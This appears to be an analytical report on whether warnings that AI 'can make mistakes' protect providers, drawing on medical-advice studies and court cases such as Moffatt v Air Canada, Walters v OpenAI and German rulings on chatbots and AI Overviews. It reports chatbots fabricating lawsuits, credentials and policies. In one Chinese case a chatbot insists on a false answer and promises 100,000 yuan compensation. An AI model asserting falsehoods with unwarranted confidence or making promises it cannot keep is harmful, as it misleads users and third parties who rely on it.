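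The clearest evidence that people struggle to judge medical answers comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of ten everyday medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some people could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

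The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, significantly worse than the control group, who didn't use them. The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases, and people using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Part of the trouble was what users told the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Users also had trouble picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions that users finally listed were correct.

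The study didn't test any warnings, and it ran from August to October 2024 on models that are now well out of date. Newer models know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues point out that this may not help ordinary users much, because a lack of medical knowledge wasn't the problem. A warning to "check important info" would not have helped the person in the dark room either, unless they knew which symptom to ask about.

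Medical training doesn't fully protect people from AI errors. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students significantly less accurate, while correct explanations didn't significantly help them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. About 70% of them consulted GPT-4o when they had the option, and those given a version with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped. But if doctors were still vulnerable to errors in their own field after 20 hours of teaching, a five-word notice is unlikely to protect their patients.

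For a patient, d, the chance that a check catches an error, may be very low. Suppose a layperson who rereads an answer and searches the web for an hour would catch one error in 20. On a $10,000 loss with a 5% chance of error, that check is worth 0.05 × 0.05 × $10,000, or $25, which may be less than the hour is worth. Asking a doctor who would catch 90% of errors is worth $450. A warning that names the right check is therefore far more useful than one that only recommends checking, because it raises d even if the provider doesn't know whether the answer is wrong.

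Such advice fits most naturally inside the answer, where models used to put it more often. Sonali Sharma, the Stanford researcher who commented on Google's health summaries, and two colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of language models' answers to medical questions with a medical disclaimer had fallen from about 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Some of those disclaimers were surely boilerplate that nobody missed. But they appeared on the subject where wrong answers do the most harm, while the line under the text box appears whatever the subject.

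Since then, DeepSeek has agreed to put notices inside answers on sensitive subjects, while Anthropic instructs Claude to keep its caveats brief.

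## Reasonable reliance: when a warned user may still trust the answer

A company sued over bad information can win by persuading the court that the user's trust in the answer was unreasonable, without proving that the user chose to take a risk. A warning is its most obvious evidence. Courts have heard this argument for decades from bankers and surveyors, and since 2024 from companies that run chatbots. The warning's prominence has mattered less than who was asking, what else that person could have done, and whether the speaker expected that person to rely on the answer.

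### Negligent misrepresentation

The usual claim is negligent misrepresentation, which compensates people who lose money by acting on carelessly given false information. Most American courts start from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute. The claimant has to show that:

1. the defendant supplied false information in the course of its business, or in a transaction in which it had a financial interest;
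2. it did so to guide others in their business transactions;
3. it failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information;
4. the claimant belonged to the limited group the information was meant for, and used it in the kind of transaction it was meant to influence;
5. the claimant justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Under the Restatement, a claimant who was careless in relying on the information recovers nothing, though many states now reduce the damages instead. A victim of fraud, however, generally has no duty to investigate the lie. A warning therefore helps a company that made an honest mistake much more than one that lied.

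English and Canadian courts use a similar list. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The duty usually arises when someone with special knowledge takes responsibility for what they tell a person they know will rely on it.

A company can use a disclaimer against this claim in two ways. It can deny that it ever took on a duty, as in "We accept no responsibility." It can also suggest, without conceding a duty, that a user who didn't check the answer was unreasonable, as in "Check important info." AI companies do the first in their terms and the second on the screen.

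Section 552 has other limits that help AI providers regardless of their warnings. It applies to business transactions, so it does not cover someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, and separate rules cover physical injury. American courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers responsible for errors in what they sell to the general public. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's publisher had no duty to check its contents. It also refused to require a warning label, because the publisher would have had to check the book to know what to warn about.

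A provider would like courts to treat it like that publisher. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the publisher sold everyone the same book by outside authors, while a chatbot uses a system the provider built to write a new answer to one person's question, which is closer to advice. But a provider can't foresee every question, and courts can find a duty more easily when the audience is small and well known to the provider. An airline answering its own passengers is therefore much more exposed to liability than a company whose assistant answers anyone on any subject.

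### A bank reference given "without responsibility"

In August 1958 a London advertising agency, Hedley Byrne, was deciding whether to place £8,000 to £9,000 of advertising for a manufacturer called Easipower. The agency would have to pay if Easipower didn't, so it had its bank ask Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, whether the company could pay that much. Heller replied by telephone that Easipower was "considered good for its normal business engagements". Easipower had an overdraft of £53,865 at the time. It soon went into liquidation, and the agency lost more than it had feared.

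Heller's note of the call records that the other bank had asked "in confidence and without responsibility on our part". In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that careless words could make a speaker liable for financial loss even without a contract. It still rejected the agency's claim, because nobody can be said to take on responsibility while disclaiming it. Lord Reid thought that a reasonable person whose judgement was being relied on could decline to answer, answer with a clear qualification, or simply answer, and that only by simply answering would he accept responsibility for taking care.

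Hedley Byrne v Heller is the best precedent an AI provider has. Heller gave its answer for free, and the person asking knew the terms beforehand. A free chatbot with a disclaimer under the text box looks much the same.

But the qualification Lord Reid had in mind was stronger than the usual AI warning. The speaker would have to deny responsibility, or make clear that the answer came without the thought or inquiry a careful answer needs. A warning that AI "can make mistakes" does neither, since careful people make mistakes too. Providers' terms of use do deny responsibility, but many users have never read them. The agency was also a business used to judging credit, and it could have protected itself by asking Easipower to pay in advance.

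The disclaimer may not have excused any carelessness. Campbell's *The Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* argues from the trial transcript that Heller's guarded reply was not negligent. The trial judge thought it was, but the Lords never heard argument on the point because the disclaimer settled the case.

### A surveyor's report with a disclaimer in red

Jean Smith wanted to buy a modest house in Norwich with a small mortgage. She paid her lender, the Abbey National, a fee of £36.89, and it hired a firm of surveyors, Eric S Bush, to value the house. The firm valued it at £16,500 and reported that no essential repairs were needed. Smith bought it for £18,000. The surveyor had noticed that the first-floor chimney breasts had been removed but didn't check what was holding up the chimneys. About 18 months later, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof into the main bedroom.

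Smith had signed a form accepting that neither the lender nor the surveyor vouched for the report, and the report repeated the disclaimer in red lettering. The speeches in Estates Gazette's *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)* show that the House of Lords did not doubt the clarity of the warning. Lord Griffiths said that under *Hedley Byrne* it would have protected the surveyors. It failed because Parliament had since passed the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, under which a business could exclude liability for negligently caused financial loss only if that was reasonable, and had to prove that it was. (A consumer would now rely on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which applies a fairness test.)

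The two cases differ first because of a statute, but the judges' view of what was reasonable depended on the buyer's situation. Lord Templeman noted that surveyors knew 90% of buyers relied on the lender's valuation and did not commission their own. Smith had in effect paid for a professional's report, though she was told on a standard form that she couldn't rely on it. A second report would have meant paying again for much the same advice, and buyers at the bottom of the market seldom had money to spare. Hedley Byrne, by contrast, had asked a stranger for a favour on agreed terms.

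The surveyors' lawyer argued, as an AI company might, that the disclaimer was clear and repeated, that buyers' solicitors ought to reinforce it, and that without it surveyors would face more claims, write gloomier reports and charge higher fees. Templeman thought these arguments were inconsistent with the Act. The lawyer also mentioned that the Abbey National had begun to offer a version of the report that carried liability, for an extra £100 on a £20,000 house. Such an option might make a disclaimer on the cheaper version fairer, but Templeman was unimpressed because the surveyor did no more work for the extra money.

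The Lords decided a second case at the same time, in which the warning was better than most AI companies' because it named the right check. Adam and Kim Harris, young first-time buyers in Kidderminster, borrowed from their local council. The form they signed denied responsibility for the condition of the house and advised them "for your own protection" to instruct their own surveyor. They didn't, and three years later a builder quoted £13,000 to make their £9,000 house safe. The Harrises also won their case. The council knew that buyers like them couldn't be expected to pay for a surveyor, so advising them to hire one did not make the disclaimer reasonable.

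The Court of Appeal had sided with the council because it held that the disclaimer prevented any duty from arising, so the 1977 Act did not apply. The Lords rejected this because every business could then escape the Act by wording its disclaimer the same way. Under the Act, a judge first asks whether there would have been a duty without the notice, and then whether it is fair to let the company rely on the notice.

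### The limits of *Smith*, and a chatbot measured against it

Lord Griffiths expressly left open how the law would treat industrial property, blocks of flats or very expensive houses, where a prudent buyer would get a survey. Five years earlier a court had upheld a valuer's disclaimer against a buyer of two shops, a maisonette and a flat. According to isurv's *Stevenson v Nationwide Building Society*, the court apparently did so because the property was not a modest home and the buyer, an estate agent, would have known about such disclaimers and the other surveys on offer. In 2017 Ireland's Supreme Court ruled three to two against a buyer who had relied on a selling agent's wrong information, because the agent had not clearly taken responsibility for it.

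Griffiths listed four matters that a judge should always consider: the parties' bargaining power, whether it was practicable to get the advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and who could better bear the loss. A chatbot user has as little bargaining power as Smith had, since nobody negotiates the disclaimer under the text box.

The same warning is fairer when the user can easily get other advice, which depends on the question. An applicant can look up a university's deadline on its website in a minute. A tenant who wants to know whether an eviction notice is valid may have nobody else to ask before the weekend, and a lawyer may cost more than the rent in dispute.

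The difficulty of the task favours the provider of a general assistant. Griffiths thought that spotting an unsupported chimney was elementary work for a surveyor. Answering any question on any subject is about as hard a task as a company could set itself. A business whose chatbot only describes its own refund rules cannot claim that its task is so hard.

Griffiths preferred to spread the cost of careless valuations over all buyers, through insurance and slightly higher fees, rather than let it ruin one of them. An AI provider with millions of subscribers could spread its losses the same way. But it could also repeat the same error to thousands of people in a week, and Griffiths accepted that a professional might reasonably limit liability for sums too large to insure. On this reasoning, a cap on damages would be easier to defend than a complete exclusion of liability. American law has no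 general counterpart to the 1977 Act, so a provider there has a better chance of enforcing either.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt, who needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. This was wrong, because Air Canada did not accept claims after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to the page with the correct policy.

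Moffatt booked two one-way flights at full price, applied for the refund within a week, and spent months corresponding with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt then went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal, which found negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

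Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a remarkable submission because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, but it did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the page with the rule more than the chatbot. Rivers found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer.

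That reasoning conflicts with a warning to "check important info", which tells customers to do what Rivers thought they had no reason to do. But he was not dealing with a displayed warning, and the decision does not show that one would have failed. Air Canada also claimed protection from the terms of its tariff, which sets out its conditions of carriage, but never produced them. Had the chatbot told customers to confirm refund rules on the linked page, the airline could have argued with some force that Moffatt only had to click the link to find the correct rule. Even then, Air Canada had written both pages, and it could have fixed the chatbot far more easily than every grieving passenger could check it.

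The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Its decisions do not bind courts, and lawyers have treated this one with some caution. In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with superficial analysis, although he expected many similar cases. The finding of carelessness in particular was thin, because the airline offered almost no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had tested it.

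DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) pairs *Moffatt* with a German ruling from May 2026 and suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell customers. The firm knew of no similar American decision by June 2026. California has already barred part of Air Canada's defence by statute. A company there can no longer argue that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still argue that the user was partly at fault, so a user's failure to check can still matter.

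### The clinic whose doctors became specialists

The German case concerns Aesthetify, a chain of beauty clinics run by two doctors known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes, though neither had completed any specialist training. When asked which specialist title they held, it replied that both were specialists in aesthetic medicine, a title that does not exist in Germany. The chatbot offered to book an appointment with each answer.

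The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued under Germany's law against unfair competition. That law applies the EU's average-consumer test. Nobody had to prove that they had relied on the chatbot's answers or lost money.

Like Air Canada, the clinic tried to distance itself from its chatbot. It said that the system worked autonomously and that its training material, the clinic's website and frequently asked questions, contained no false claims about specialist titles. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on 12 May 2026 that the chatbot was a technical tool over which the clinic had sufficient control. As the law firm Härting explains, the court did not regard the AI as a third party whose conduct the clinic merely had to supervise, so the false answers were the clinic's own. The clinic showed that it had this control when, after the association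 complained, it had an instruction and a keyword filter added and the false answers stopped. The court thought the clinic could have done that before launch, since people considering cosmetic procedures would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications.

The clinic also argued more broadly that the answers could not have affected anyone's decision, because the public knows that AI makes mistakes and would in any case look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The judges replied that there was no such general rule of experience. In their view, many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They added that if customers distrusted AI answers, the clinic would probably not have chosen a chatbot to talk to them.

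The judges cited no evidence about what consumers believe, and the first part of their answer is debatable. The American survey by Kelley and colleagues suggests that most people do know that AI makes mistakes. But the clinic also needed them to know that they had to check every answer before relying on it, and few respondents said they always checked. The judges' remark about the clinic's motives is clever but a little hasty, since a business may install a chatbot simply because it is cheaper than a receptionist. Even so, a company that expects customers to book appointments based on a chatbot's answers is in a weak position to call their trust unreasonable.

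The judgment mentions no warning in the chat window, so the clinic was relying only on what the public supposedly knew about AI errors. A visible notice would have given it a better but still weak argument, since "can make mistakes" would hardly make a patient doubt a plain yes to a question about a doctor's title. The court also left open whether a company is responsible for errors that a user provokes with leading questions.

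The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay the association €260 in costs. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and the ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

### The campus that did not exist

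Warnings did help an AI provider in one Chinese case. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that the university did not have. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. After Liang showed it the university's official admissions information, it conceded the error and recommended that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

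The court announced in December 2025 that Liang had lost. It has not published the full judgment, but a Chinese newspaper report, Song and Wu's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), gives its reasoning. The report's title calls the case the country's first tort suit over an AI hallucination. The court reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise. It also found that the promise did not count as the company's, partly because ordinary social understanding and commercial practice gave Liang no basis for reasonably relying on it.

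The court applied that finding on reliance to the offer of compensation. For the false answer about the campus, it instead asked whether the provider had been careless, and it set out three duties. A provider must strictly screen out illegal content. It must tell users prominently that answers may be inaccurate, and add an immediate warning where serious interests are at stake. It must also use the industry's usual technical measures to make answers more accurate.

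The defendant had put notices on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, which has the model look up documents before it answers. The Hangzhou court found that these measures met the provider's duty of care. It treated the warnings as part of that care, alongside work on the system itself, and not as a way to shift the loss to the user by making their trust unreasonable. Nothing in the court's scheme suggests that a provider could post a notice and neglect the engineering.

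CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the court would expect more from services in health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. Users are least able to check answers in those fields.

The case was an easy test of warnings because Liang had spotted the error himself. He claimed to have missed a chance to apply but gave no evidence of any loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially influenced his decision. He would have lost even if the screen had shown no warnings. In a comment published with the report, Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, still advised the public to use generative AI as an aid for looking things up and to verify what it produces. That is fair advice for a question about a campus, since the university's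 website was free and a better source. It is less useful to someone like Moffatt, who was already on the website of the company that made the rule.

### When the user is a lawyer

Courts have been unsympathetic to lawyers who trusted AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case in which lawyers cited decisions invented by ChatGPT, Steven Schwartz had asked the chatbot whether one of them was real, and it had said yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. It also counted heavily against the lawyers that they stood by the decisions after the airline's lawyers and the judge had questioned whether the cases existed.

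Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A chatbot's warning adds nothing to that duty, and Judge Castel could have imposed the same fine if ChatGPT had carried no warning.

Professional duty changes the answer partly because other people rely on the professional. Smith relied on her surveyor, and the client, the opponent and the judge similarly rely on a lawyer's work. In an English case from June 2025, a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, a solicitor instead relied on his client. He filed a statement in which 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. He had taken them from the client, who had done the research with AI. The High Court found it extraordinary that a lawyer should rely on a client for the accuracy of legal research, and warned that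 lawyers who use AI must check the results against authoritative sources.

Checking is also easier and more reliable for lawyers than for most users, because lawyers have access to legal databases and the training to use them. When a lawyer skips the check, other people bear the consequences. In a California insurance dispute in 2025, a retired judge overseeing the exchange of evidence found a brief's authorities persuasive until he looked them up and discovered that some did not exist. He ordered the two law firms involved to pay about $31,000.

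The duty also applies to people who are not lawyers. In 2024 a Missouri appeals court ordered a man who had represented himself to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's costs because 22 of the 24 cases in his brief were fictitious. He said an online consultant had prepared the brief, but the court held him responsible because he had filed it. This suggests that presenting an answer to others as reliable matters more than having a professional licence. On that view, a company that puts a chatbot on its website is in much the same position as the lawyer, so neither Air Canada nor Schwartz could use the AI's fallibility as an excuse.

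If Schwartz had sued OpenAI to recover his fine, he would probably have lost on reliance because, much like the estate agent who bought the shops, he was a trained professional with a quick way to check. A client who loses a case because their lawyer relied on invented citations has a much better claim against that lawyer.

Courts have been less sure what to expect of the people who receive AI fabrications. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and not realised that it would make up quotations. The court refused his opponents' request for their legal costs, partly because they had not noticed the fabrications either.

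## People harmed who never saw the warning

Moffatt, Smith and Liang all dealt directly with the business or system that misled them, so somebody could have warned them. A person whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief may never have opened the app. In that case, the notice argument fails at its fifth premise, that the person harmed received the warning. The company cannot argue that this person took a risk or agreed to a term.

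A disclaimer can still matter in a defamation case because it may change what the output means to whoever reads it, and because it may count as evidence that the company was careful. A Georgia court accepted both arguments in May 2025. A year later, a Munich court rejected an argument like the first and did not need to consider the second.

### Why a warned reader may not bother to check

A warning that works perfectly on its readers may still not protect anyone else. In the formula for when a check is worth making, L is the reader's own loss. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about an applicant for a flat, and it answers that a previous landlord sued the applicant over unpaid rent. The landlord has read the warning and puts the chance of error at 10%. Searching the court records would take $10 worth of time and catch 80% of errors. But there are other good applicants, so turning away a reliable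 tenant costs the landlord only about $50. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $50, or $4, which is less than the $10 it costs, so a sensible landlord skips it.

If the applicant loses $3,000 by missing out on the flat, a landlord who counted that loss as well as their own would value the check at $244. The warning can't close the gap between that figure and what the check is worth to the landlord alone, because the landlord already knows the answer might be wrong.

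An employer with twenty CVs and a customer choosing between builders are in much the same position. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, saying that customers had cancelled contracts after AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River.

### The lawsuit that ChatGPT invented

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor-in-chief of the gun news site AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state. According to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. He then gave it a link to the document, and it replied that it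 had no access to the internet.

Riehl tried the link twice more, and this time ChatGPT produced a summary, but the case it described did not exist. In it, the foundation's founder, Alan Gottlieb, was suing a man called Mark Walters for embezzling the foundation's money. ChatGPT also supplied the full text of the invented complaint. The real Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights and had never been the foundation's treasurer.

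When Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the foundation had sued Ferguson. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, consulted his business partner and then Gottlieb. According to the ABA Journal, he established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. He never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

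### Why Walters lost

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

A statement can be defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it to state actual facts. Cason held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have done so. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen repeated warnings about errors. In the same session, ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and had no information about the period in question.

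Under Georgia law, Walters had to prove at least negligence. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had failed to do it. He argued that releasing a system known to make things up was careless. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) called Walters a nationally known public figure, and Cason agreed that he was a public figure. He therefore also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was. Walters objected that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT made one up. That is a good objection, but his claim would have failed anyway because he hadn't proved negligence either.

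Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. Courts sometimes presume that a libel did damage, but Cason ruled out that presumption because of this admission. Walters could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

OpenAI's warnings helped its defense on fault as well as on the meaning of the output, much as the provider's warnings had helped in the Hangzhou case. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them as industry-leading, and Walters did not try to rebut that evidence.

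### How much depended on Riehl

Cason's finding on meaning covers a reader who had already seen ChatGPT make things up and who knew the supposed plaintiff well enough to ask him. It also depended partly on specific warnings. A user who is told that ChatGPT cannot open links knows not to trust its summary of a linked document. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a local builder is honest will usually get only the generic warning.

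Even for Riehl, the finding is debatable. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted Riehl's testimony that the output was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also testified that he had not believed ChatGPT's message that it lacked internet access, because it then made convincing statements that it had access. In the advertising cases, a qualifier that contradicts the main message usually fails to correct it, but here the contradictions helped OpenAI, whose expert called them red flags.

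The weakest step in Cason's reasoning is her conclusion that a user like Riehl would not have taken the output as fact "without attempting to verify it". Journalists try to verify most accusations that reach them. An anonymous letter that calls a treasurer a thief is still an accusation, even if a careful editor checks it before believing it. Riehl went to Gottlieb, which suggests that he took the output seriously.

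Older cases about labels support the same conclusion. In *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), which Walters cited, a woman had recognised herself as a character in a novel. Georgia's Court of Appeals held that, even when a book is called fiction, the test is whether readers could reasonably take the passages to describe actual facts about her.

OpenAI could instead cite the evangelist Jerry Falwell's suit against *Hustler* magazine over a spoof advertisement about his first sexual experience. The small print called the advertisement a parody, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine. But the story was so absurd that nobody would have believed it even without the small print. ChatGPT's story about Walters came with a plausible case name and a complete legal complaint. Before the ruling, AEI observed that OpenAI was in effect asking the court to have users treat ChatGPT's output as fiction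 for the purposes of defamation law. That description fits poorly because people use ChatGPT to look things up.

### Should a blanket warning be enough?

Walters's brief compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". If "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were a defence, he argued, libel law would be very different. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls his suit terrible but raises a similar concern, that nobody can win this kind of suit if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim.

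AEI defends the outcome because it gives companies reason to warn users and reduce errors, and gives journalists reason to check what a chatbot tells them. The point about journalists is persuasive, since a newspaper that printed the accusation could itself be sued and usually has the means to check. The point about companies is weaker, because a warning costs almost nothing while reducing errors is expensive. If a warning defeated every claim, defamation law would give companies no reason to reduce errors.

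Cason's ruling on fault creates a better incentive because it depends partly on the work a company has done. But Goldman's blog points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard a court will judge it by.

Walters also argued that OpenAI's constant warnings about ChatGPT's factual errors showed that the company knew it was publishing falsehoods. He added that Sam Altman had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Cason held that knowing that some outputs are false does not amount to knowing that a particular output probably is. That reasoning is sensible the first time an error appears, since OpenAI said that it could not feasibly have people review every output. It is much weaker once somebody has complained about a specific falsehood and the system repeats it.

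### The publisher in Munich

A Munich publishing house faced that problem in early 2026. It owns 12 imprints and sells their books and magazines through an online shop. When somebody typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Searching for the name with that word produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do.

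The summary had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. On 2 February the publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. According to the publisher, a search on 10 February still brought up much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

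On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I, or LG München I (2026), held in case 26 O 869/26 that the statements in an AI Overview were Google's own. The judges reasoned that AI Overviews contain conclusions and wording of their own, and this one included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires ordinary search engines to act only after they learn of an obvious violation, because people could hardly use the internet without them. The Munich judges declined to extend this rule to AI Overviews, because people can find their way around the internet without them. Under German law, whoever causes an unlawful interference can be ordered to stop it, even if they were not at fault.

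Google argued that readers could see that the summary came from other websites and could follow the links to check it. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know they must not blindly trust AI-generated information. The court accepted in paragraph 43 of the judgment that this might be true, but held that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it.

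German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers. Many people read only the cover, so a headline that makes a complete claim can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The judges thought the overview was similar because it made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. They added that if everybody had to treat the feature as unreliable and check every link, it would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. The Hamm court had made a similar point about the beauty clinic's chatbot 16 days earlier.

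A clear notice above each overview may help Google, since the court could no longer say that the overview gave no hint of being unreliable. But a generic notice probably would not have changed the result, because the judges were prepared to assume that users already know they have to check the overviews.

The ruling is only a preliminary injunction, issued in fast-track proceedings. The publisher only had to make its case credible, which it did mainly with a sworn statement that it had no connection with the other companies. The injunction forbids Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awards no damages. The court also refused part of the publisher's request. For example, it did not ban the claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because the judges did not think the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it.

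Google said in June that it planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). German procedure does not let injunction cases of this kind reach the Federal Court of Justice, so that court can settle the question only in ordinary proceedings.

### Grok in Hamburg, perfume in Berlin

Eight months before the Munich ruling, a court in Hamburg barred xAI from repeating a claim written by its chatbot, Grok. On 6 August 2025, Grok answered a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, and Grok wrote that it got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly.

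xAI had the opportunity to respond and offered nothing on the facts, so the court treated the statement as false. In its order of 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) applied the standard of the average reader. The judges did not accept that people discount a statement merely because an AI wrote it. Grok itself described its answers as fact-based, they noted, so users would give them particular weight. By presenting the statement on Grok's account, xAI had made it its own.

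That order was also preliminary, and it is a weaker precedent than the Munich judgment because xAI did not contest the facts. xAI's terms warn that Grok may hallucinate, but the order does not mention them. They would have been a poor defence anyway, because Grok's answer was a public post and people who saw it may never have used Grok or read its terms.

By contrast, on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, the Regional Court Berlin II rejected a claim over AI search results about "scent twins", perfumes that imitate better-known ones. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought that users understand such results as summaries of other people's websites, and that the search company only provides the technical framework.

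The two rulings do not directly conflict. The Berlin claimants relied on trademark and unfair-competition law, and kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* reports that the unfair-competition claims failed because the parties were not competitors. Whether a summary is a company's advertising is also a different question from whether it is the company's statement. But the courts disagree about what ordinary users think they are reading. If Google's appeal succeeds, the most likely reason is that the appeal court shares the Berlin court's view of users.

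### What explains the different results

Walters might well have obtained an injunction in Munich. He would not have had to prove negligence or any loss. The judges would have asked how an average user understood the output, regardless of what Riehl knew about chatbots. German courts usually presume that a company that has infringed someone's rights once may do so again.

The publisher would have had a harder case in Georgia. To win damages, it would have had to show what a reasonable company would have done to prevent the error and, unless the law presumed damage, what harm the error had caused. It would still have had a stronger case than Walters. Google's slow response to a specific complaint is some evidence of carelessness, and anyone who ran the search could have seen the overview. A judge would have had to consider ordinary readers, most of whom, unlike the reader in Walters's case,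 had not just seen the system make mistakes.

An order to stop repeating a falsehood also burdens a company less than damages for every error, although the company may find it hard to guarantee that a system that writes a new answer each time will never repeat it. Cason feared that liability without fault would make it impossible to operate a chatbot. Google's lawyers warned the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges noted that the lawyers had not substantiated this.

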